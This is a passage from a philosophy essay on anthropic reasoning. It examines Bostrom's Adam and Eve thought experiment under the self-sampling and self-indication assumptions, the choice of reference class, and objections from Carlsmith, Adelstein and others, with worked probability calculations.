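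*An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* points out, however, that the effect disappears if Adam and Eve expect other worlds to hold billions of people, because those people belong in the reference class. With two trillion people elsewhere, another two billion in Eden would hardly change how surprising it is to be Eve, so her risk of conceiving would stay close to one half. But she would have to be extremely sure that these people exist. If she began with even a 1% credence that she and Adam were alone, SSA would make her nearly certain of it, because being one of the first two people in Eden is much more probable if nobody else exists. Her risk would then fall back to about one in a billion.

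### Should Eve act on it?

Eve can't work out what to do from a high credence alone. Evidential decision theory recommends the act you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen, while causal decision theory recommends the act you expect to cause the best results. UN++ is the only case for which Bostrom asks how to act, and he doesn't think the answer can show whether SSA is true, because SSA's supporters will call whatever it implies rational and its critics will disagree.

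Bostrom finds that a non-causal theory would recommend UN++'s plan if the bursts were bad enough, because adopting it would be evidence that they won't happen. On a causal theory, the plan is pointless unless it can stop a burst. But if a long run of missing bursts would amount to paranormal causation, UN++'s decision is evidence about whether it has paranormal powers. If it expects to adopt the plan, it has reason to think the plan will work, and so to adopt it, whereas if it expects to decline, it has reason to decline. UN++ should therefore choose whatever it initially guesses it will choose, which Bostrom calls a "somewhat degenerate decision problem".

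Something similar happens to Eve without any paranormal causes. Bostrom doesn't do this calculation, which assumes that whether she is fertile tonight is already settled, with even odds, and doesn't depend on her decision. Her initial probability of embracing Adam is again one half.

| What is true tonight | Before counting birth rank | After counting birth rank |
|---|---|---|
| She embraces Adam and is fertile | 1/4 | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
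| She embraces Adam and is not fertile | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She refrains and is fertile | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| She refrains and is not fertile | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Before Eve decides, her credence that she is fertile, and so would conceive if she embraced Adam, is 1/3. Her credence conditional on embracing him is about 10⁻⁹. Under evidential decision theory, she should use the conditional credence and go ahead. Under causal decision theory, she should use the unconditional one, so if a child would be ten times as bad as the embrace is good, a one-in-three risk is too high and she should refrain.

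But the one-in-three figure depends on what she expects to do. If her credence that she will embrace Adam is e, her credence that she is fertile is about (1 − e)/2. An Eve who is 90% sure that she will embrace him puts the risk at 5%, which is low enough to go ahead. With these stakes, causal decision theory tells her to embrace Adam if she is more than 80% sure that she will, and to refrain if she is less sure, so she too should do what she already expects to do.

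This instability disappears if conception is a matter of chance after the embrace. Under a causal theory that uses known objective chances, her risk is then the ordinary one half, however confident she is that she will or won't embrace Adam. She could agree with the serpent that if she embraces him she will almost certainly not conceive, and still refuse because the embrace has a 50% chance of causing a child. A defender of SSA can therefore keep Eve from acting foolishly, but only by having her ignore, when she acts, a credence that is rational under SSA.

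## Which changes to the assumption remove the result, and at what cost?

Bostrom would rather change SSA than have Eve ignore it when she acts. His 2001 paper left open whether a narrower reference class could block the serpent's conclusion. *Observation Selection Theory*, the tenth chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, says it can, if people may change their reference class as they learn more. The main alternative is to keep the reference class unchanged and add the self-indication assumption (SIA), the principle that your existence is evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers. Either change can bring Eve's risk of conceiving back to one half.

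### From observers to observer-moments

SSA deals with uncertainty about who you are, but not about what time it is. Bostrom therefore divides each observer's life into brief time-segments called observer-moments. His strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA) is that you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. For example, Mr. Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists, spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2, and can't remember how long he has been anywhere. He has twice as many observer-moments in Room 1 as in Room 2, so under SSSA his credence that he is in Room 1 should always be 2/3.

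This alone doesn't help Eve, because if everybody lives equally long, having a child still shrinks her share of all observer-moments by a factor of a billion. The reference class has to shrink too, and Bostrom tests this on a new version of the Incubator. A machine tosses a fair coin. On tails it creates one observer, who has a black beard. On heads it creates two in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. Everyone spends the first hour in the dark and the second in the light with a mirror. Each hour of each life counts as one observer-moment.

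Suppose the light comes on and you see a black beard. If all the moments belong to one class, yours is one of two on tails and one of four on heads. Then

P(heads | I see a black beard) = (1/4 × 1/2) / (1/4 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3.

This is the serpent's reasoning on a small scale, since it favours the outcome with fewer observers. Now put the moments in the dark in one class, those that see a black beard in another and those that see a white beard in a third. Whichever way the coin fell, every moment in your class sees a black beard, so

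P(heads | I see a black beard) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/2.

A white beard still proves heads, and anyone in the dark still gives heads a credence of 1/2.

Bostrom doesn't repeat the calculation for Eve, but it is easy to adapt. If her class contains only moments at which someone doesn't yet know whether this embrace will produce a child, it excludes all her descendants, because they know. The class then contains only her and Adam whether or not she conceives, so her risk stays at one half. But the class has to exclude almost all her descendants. If she would have two billion descendants and one in a million of them belonged in her class, those 2,000 people would outnumber the couple by a thousand to one, and her risk would fall to about one in a thousand. The class also can't contain everyone who wonders about a pregnancy, because many of her descendants will wonder about their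 own.

### Which moments belong together?

The simplest choice would be the narrowest class, which contains only moments that you can't tell apart from your own. Bostrom rejects it because of cases like the following. Two theories, equally probable at the start, each imply that there are three people in three rooms. On the first theory, two have black beards and one has a white beard, and on the second the numbers are reversed. Learning that you have a black beard should raise your credence in the first theory to 2/3, and it does if all three people are in your class. With the narrowest class, your credence stays at 1/2, because everyone in that class has a black beard on either theory.

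The same failure would undermine cosmology. In a large enough universe, somebody will observe almost any value for the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, if only through an illusion. We observe about 2.7 kelvin, but with the narrowest reference class, this observation could not favour a theory on which nearly everyone observes 2.7 kelvin over one on which hardly anyone does.

Bostrom explains in the next chapter, *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, that a reference class only slightly wider than the narrowest avoids the problem. This leaves a broad range of permissible classes, and he suspects the choice among them will remain partly subjective, like the choice of prior probabilities in ordinary reasoning. For example, Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads when she wakes can be 1/2, 2/5 or close to 1/3, depending on her reference class and on who else exists.

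Bostrom considers an argument more rigorous the less it depends on the choice of reference class. The argument that we are not victims of a cosmic illusion is one of the more rigorous ones, because it works with any class that a reasonable person could choose. The serpent's argument works only for people who choose a very inclusive class, and Bostrom says that "we are under no rational obligation to do so".

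Bostrom's reason for resisting such a class applies better to the Doomsday argument than to Eve. People in the far future may have very different concerns from ours, or minds that run on computers. Eve's grandchildren would be ordinary people, and the obvious difference is that they know how the embrace turned out. This suggests that the class should contain only those who are still uncertain about the question, a rule Bostrom hints at but doesn't adopt. The rule fits both of his beard cases. In the new Incubator, someone with a white beard knows that the coin landed heads, whereas nobody in the three rooms knows which theory is true.

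But this rule fails in a case that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses against the narrowest reference class in *A Stranger Priority?* (2022). God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people either way. On tails all ten have red jackets, and on heads one has a red jacket and nine have blue ones. If your jacket is red, you should think tails ten times as probable as heads. But the people in blue know that the coin fell heads, so the rule leaves them out of the reference class, and your probability for tails stays at 1/2. Bostrom would need one rule for Eve and another for cases where the number of people is fixed.

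Carlsmith complains more generally that Bostrom picks reference classes for the answers they give, and that nobody has explained what would make one class the right one. He imagines a class that includes himself, Winston Churchill and the 47 pigs that acted in the film *Babe*. He grants that the comparison with prior probabilities helps, but still thinks the most attractive form of SSA uses the class of all observer-moments, which would bring back the serpent's advice.

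### Counting existence as evidence

SIA makes a populous world more probable before Eve considers her place in it. With a 50% chance of pregnancy on medical grounds, and two billion people in total if she has a child, her odds change as follows:

| What Eve takes into account | Odds of a child to no child |
|---|---|
| Medical evidence | 1 to 1 |
| She exists (SIA) | 1,000,000,000 to 1 |
| She is one of the first two people | 1 to 1 |

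The cancellation works for any population. In a world of n people, SIA multiplies the probability by n and Eve's birth rank multiplies it by 2/n. The product is always 2, so the odds between worlds don't change. If Eve's medical evidence puts the chance of pregnancy at 99%, it stays at 99%, and the chance of Lazy Adam's deer appearing returns to one in ten thousand.

The astronomer Brian Lacki finds the middle step absurd in *The Noonday Argument* (2021). Lacki points out that we do not start by thinking a galactic future 10²⁰ times more likely than extinction in 2100, and then return to even odds when we learn that we live in 2021. Carlsmith prefers a version of SIA that avoids this step by counting only the people who, for all you know, might be you. Eve knows exactly who she is, and there is one such person whether or not she conceives, so her credence that she will conceive never has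 to change.

SIA has a counterintuitive consequence, which Bostrom illustrates with a story known as the Presumptuous Philosopher. In 2100, physicists have two equally good theories of the universe. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the larger universe a trillion times more probable. Nothing cancels that factor here, since the philosopher has no birth rank that would be less likely in the larger universe.

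Under SIA, Eve would be presumptuous too if she were less sure that she and Adam were alone. Suppose her credence is one in a million that there are a billion billion other Edens, each with an Eve in exactly her situation. SIA then raises the odds in favour of those Edens to about a trillion to one. Her risk of conceiving is still one half, but she is now almost certain that she lives in a vast universe she has never observed. In *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, Adelstein accepts an even stronger conclusion, that SIA gives us strong reason to think every possible person exists. He defends this by saying that some philosophers already hold views with the same consequence for other reasons.

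Adelstein and Carlsmith both argue that SSA is just as presumptuous as SIA. In Carlsmith's example, two theories place the Earth at the centre of a finite sphere but disagree about the sphere's size. The extra observers in the larger sphere can tell that they are not at the centre, so SIA gives no reason beyond the physical evidence to favour either theory, whereas SSA strongly favours the smaller sphere. Adelstein imagines archaeologists who find good evidence that quadrillions of people just like us lived in prehistory. Under SSA, we should suspect the evidence, because if those people had existed, it would be very surprising for us to live so late.

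SSA is worse, in their view, because it also gives people confidence about chance events that haven't happened yet. Adelstein says that under SIA you may be sure that a poker game a century ago produced a run of royal flushes, if that run led to an enormous number of people. You may not be sure of the same run in a game still to be played, because the people who would come afterwards also make it less likely that you would be this early. Eve's Card Trick shows that the difference depends on when those people would exist, not only on when the chance event happens. Adam has already shuffled the pack, but SIA leaves the probability of the queen of spades at one in 52, because the people whose existence depends on the card would all come after Eve.

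Carlsmith describes a strange consequence of this kind for SIA. A boulder is rolling towards a puppy. You set up a machine that will make a trillion copies of you, memories included, in sealed white rooms if the boulder swerves, and then you enter a white room yourself. Under SIA, you should beforehand be almost certain that the puppy will die. Once inside, you can't tell whether you are a copy, and you should be confident that the boulder swerved. If the chance of a swerve was one in ten thousand, the odds in its favour are now a hundred million to one. You could therefore predict that you would become sure of something you had good reason to disbelieve. Carlsmith admits that this is awkward, but he thinks SSA is worse because, under SSA, you should expect such schemes to work before you try them if the extra people are not copies of you.

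In 2006, the statistician Radford Neal proposed another way to avoid reference classes. The only evidence you use is that somebody exists with all your memories and everything else you know. A woman with Eve's memories exists whether or not Eve conceives, so Eve's risk is again one half. This approach has much the same drawback as SIA. Suppose a woman has spent her whole life in a cell and begins with no idea of even the order of magnitude of the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) shows that she could conclude from her own existence that this chance is almost certainly above one in a thousand.

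Brewer and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the observer is also selected at random from all N observers, which adds a factor of 1/N. They don't discuss Eve, but her factor would be 1/2 if she has no child and one in two billion if she has one, which gives the serpent's figure again. They accept such penalties on larger populations in the Doomsday argument, and they regard the people whom the penalties mislead as unlucky, much as Bostrom regards the prisoners in red cells.

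### Adam before he knows who he is

Adelstein argues that narrowing the reference class doesn't avoid the serpent's conclusion, because the conclusion follows from ordinary updating. He imagines that God has created only Adam, who doesn't know who he is or what year it is. Adam rejects SIA and thinks it equally likely that the first human has no descendants or enough to bring the total to ten billion people. If there are ten billion people, he is very unlikely to be the first, but if there is only one, he must be. When a voice tells him that he is the first human, his credence that the first human has descendants should therefore fall from 1/2 to about one in ten billion.

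God now adds that Adam will have a wife and billions of descendants unless twenty coins all land heads. The chance of twenty heads is about one in a million, but Adam's birth rank favours it by ten billion to one, so he should be about 99.99% confident of it. Adelstein finds this as implausible as the deer case. Adam can't avoid the conclusion by excluding later people from his reference class, because before the voice spoke he didn't know that he wasn't one of them.

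Bostrom had met this kind of argument in 2002, because the original Incubator also moves from ignorance to knowledge. He grants that someone in the dark should think, "If I have a black beard, the coin probably fell tails." But when the light comes on, that person learns their beard colour and loses the information that their present moment is in the dark, since "this observer-moment" now refers to a different moment. Because the new evidence isn't just the old evidence plus a beard colour, the old conditional credence need not apply. By the same reasoning, Adam could change reference class when he hears the voice and stay at 1/2. Bostrom claims only that such a change is permissible, not that it is rationally required.

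David Builes defended a similar view in a 2020 doctoral thesis at MIT. As Adelstein describes it, you should find the two hypotheses equally likely before you learn your place, think it unlikely that you are early if there are many people, and still find the hypotheses equally likely if you learn that you are early. Adelstein objects that Adam would then expect his credence that there are many people to rise. Adam has about a 50% chance of hearing that he is not the first human, which would make him certain that there are many people. If he hears that he is the first, he stays at 50%, a pattern Adelstein calls "heads I win, tails we're even". On average he will end up at about 75%, and if he expects that, he should be there already.

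The same mismatch lets an outsider take money from Adam. Before the voice speaks, Adam is almost certain that if he is the first human, he will have no descendants. So he would accept almost nothing for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first human has descendants, with the sale void if he is not that human. After the voice speaks, he would pay 50 cents to buy the ticket back. The outsider gains 50 cents whether or not Adam has children. Bostrom's best argument for SSA in the Dungeon was that any other credence would expose the prisoners to a sure loss of this kind.

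Bostrom could reply that people who lose information can be exploited without being irrational, but Adam hasn't forgotten anything. The only change is that "I am ignorant now" has become "I was ignorant a minute ago". Changes like this happen whenever time passes, and they don't usually stop us from updating in the normal way. Someone in Carlsmith's white room has lost much more, since they no longer know whether they are the original or a copy. The predictable change in credence under SIA is therefore easier to excuse than Adam's refusal to update.

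A result about Sleeping Beauty makes the refusal look worse. If she changes her class when she learns that it is Monday, she can have a credence of 1/2 in heads both before and after, which is called double halfing. Now suppose that the researchers toss a second coin on Tuesday that affects nothing. On waking, a double halfer has credence 1/2 that it is Monday and the toss lands heads, and 1/4 that it is Tuesday, when the toss has an even chance of heads. Her credence that today's toss lands heads is therefore 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, though both coins are fair. A thirder, whose credence in heads on the first toss is 1/3, gets 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, argues that double halfers must treat Beauty's evidence as admissible for Monday's toss but inadmissible for today's.

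Adelstein's argument leaves three main options. Bostrom and Builes can keep moderate credences about both births and universes, but only by letting Adam disregard what he previously thought the news would show. Adelstein can let Adam update normally, but must then share the philosopher's confidence that the universe is huge. Anyone who insists on normal updating and rejects SIA must accept the serpent's advice.

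A more radical response denies that Adam needed a definite credence about who he was. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that no way of assigning purely self-locating credences, which concern only your own place in the world, is rationally compelling. If that is right, reason doesn't require Adam to think that he is probably not the first of ten billion people, and Adelstein's argument lacks its starting point. But the Dungeon prisoners know everything about their world except which cell they are in, so reason would no longer require them to be 90% confident that their cells are blue.
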